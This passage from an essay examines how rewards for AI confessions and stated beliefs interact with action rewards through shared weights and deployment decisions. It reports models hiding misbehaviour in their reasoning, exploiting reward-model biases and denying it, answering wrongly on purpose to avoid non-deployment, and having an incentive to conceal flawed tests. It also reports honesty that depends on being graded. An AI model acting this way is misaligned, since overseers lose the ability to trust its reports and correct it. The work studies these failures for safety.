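Sin and colleagues avoid this by training in simulators that can calculate the *posterior*, the exact probability of each answer given the evidence so far. Scored against the posterior, "cups 2, 4" earns −0.07, leaving all four cups open earns −2.64, and naming only cup 4 earns −9.92. These scores are the same wherever the cylinder is, so a lucky guess earns nothing extra.

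The paper's main method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs, rewards the agent's action instead of using this score. It gives about 0 for lifting another cup and −7.42 for answering while two cups remain possible. The agent writes its belief before each action, but the reward doesn't depend on what it writes. Across three models and three benchmarks, the method raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points over the untrained models.

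One variant includes a score for the stated belief, and a comparison shows what that score contributes. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which wrote down its beliefs in every condition. HiddenGames contains new versions of the training tasks, while the other two benchmarks are unfamiliar to the model. The three trained versions of the model used the same amount of data.

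| Rewarded part | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Action | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Action and stated belief | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Stated belief | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

Adding the belief reward to the action reward made this model's statements more accurate. On HiddenGames, they named exactly the answers that the evidence allowed on 57% of turns, up from 39%. But the agent didn't solve more tasks. When its statement named a single answer, it committed to that answer 95% of the time, even if the evidence still allowed several, compared with 44% without the belief reward. A reward for accurate reports can therefore improve the reports while leaving the agent's decisions no better, or worse.

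Stating a belief honestly is also different from having an accurate belief. An agent that misreads a picture and honestly reports its mistaken conclusion gets a low score, because the posterior reflects what the evidence supports, not what the network believes. And few real jobs have a simulator that can list every possible answer. A coding agent can state the probability that a hidden test will pass, but nobody can calculate the exact probability that its design will still suit the user in a year.

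### One network writes both texts

The causal graph for confessions has no arrow from the answer's reward to the confession, but the same network writes both texts. Each training update changes the weights that produce later answers and confessions. A diagram of a single run omits this effect because it represents the rules for writing the two texts as if training could adjust them separately.

A short calculation shows how the effect spreads. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $J_A(\theta)$ the expected reward for answers and $J_C(\theta)$ the expected reward for confessions. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $J_A$, the confession reward changes by approximately

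$$\eta\;\nabla J_A(\theta)\cdot\nabla J_C(\theta).$$

Training the answers also improves the confessions if the product is positive, and makes them worse if it is negative. The product is guaranteed to be zero only if the answers and confessions depend on different weights. The same product appears when training takes a step on the confession reward, so training the confessions can also affect the answers.

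The effects of training sometimes spread in useful ways. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) taught models to admit simple factual errors and then questioned models that had hidden objectives. The paper's 2025 version describes the training data as 385 school-level questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. After either answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly. These 770 exchanges contained nothing about hidden objectives. Yet questioning the trained models identified hidden objectives almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The untrained models lied, and questioning them scored 0.

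Other evidence comes from the chain of thought, which developers often try to leave unrewarded so that it stays informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that rewarding final answers for looking good can also put pressure on the reasoning, because much of the same network produces both. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, although the company is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on that reasoning. It hasn't established the cause, so shared weights are only a possible explanation. The experiment with the cups is a more direct example. Its main reward didn't depend on the agent's stated beliefs, but each update covered the whole turn, and the statements changed along with the actions.

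The simplest proposed remedy is to avoid rewarding or penalizing the text that developers want to keep informative. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI took this approach with the reasoning of two open models because earlier research had found that models penalized for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. This removes direct pressure on the text but not the indirect pressure that spreads through the model's weights. Another remedy is to prompt the model to be transparent when it is used. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), such prompts generally made a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor, though in one test they made it slightly less useful.

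A stronger remedy uses separate weights for the honest report. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts an honest reviewer in an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that the software can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer, so training the adapter can't change the answers. Users never see the review, and the software deletes it before the conversation continues.

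They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Trained model, best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model could judge only from the text, so its 46.1% reflects how much the answers alone revealed. The adapter's reviews sometimes named the invented bias that had led to an answer, which an outsider couldn't have known. Dietz and colleagues trained each set-up once and report the best of several prompts for each, so 96.6% may be somewhat inflated.

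Training the adapter doesn't change the main network's answers, but the reviewer also uses the main network's weights, so further training of the main network can change the reviews. Designers would have to test the reviewer again after each round of that training. Separating the two completely would prevent these changes but could deprive the reviewer of useful information. Barak and colleagues point out that a model confessing with its own weights can draw on the internal activity behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They haven't yet measured how much this improves confessions.

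### The path through trust and deployment

Even with two separate rewards, a confession can affect what happens to the model later. Developers read confessions to find flaws in their training tasks and to decide how far to trust a model:

```
confession --> developers' trust --> changes to training, deployment --> later rewards
```

Suppose an honest confession earns 0.9 on average and concealment earns 0.5, so honesty gains 0.4. The confession doesn't lower the reward for the agent's current answer, but it reveals a flawed test, which the developers then fix. If exploiting that test would have earned the agent an extra 0.3 on each later task, an agent whose objective included those tasks would conceal the flaw when it expected at least two of them.

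As with the manager in the coding example, this path affects training only if the algorithm credits a confession with rewards from later tasks. Designers can keep the 0.4 decisive by scoring each confession separately.

A model may still have learned from other training that its reports influence its future. One of the tests in Barak and colleagues' follow-up told the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Some models respond by giving wrong answers on purpose. This was the test on which confessions seemed to get worse with training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay within the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but the missing reason is the most important part for someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

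A model's honesty may also depend on whether it believes its confession is being graded. A model that follows the grader's preferences, like Højmark and colleagues' late o3 checkpoint, could confess truthfully throughout training but less truthfully in ordinary use, where no judge scores the confession.

This path would matter more if confessions became a condition for deployment. OpenAI has said it won't let monitoring decline further than some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. If confessions counted toward that limit, a model's own reports would help determine whether its developers released it. Developers could weaken this path by comparing a random sample of confessions with records the model can't edit, and basing the release decision on how often the two agree. Admitting many faults would then count in the model's favor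 when the faults are real.
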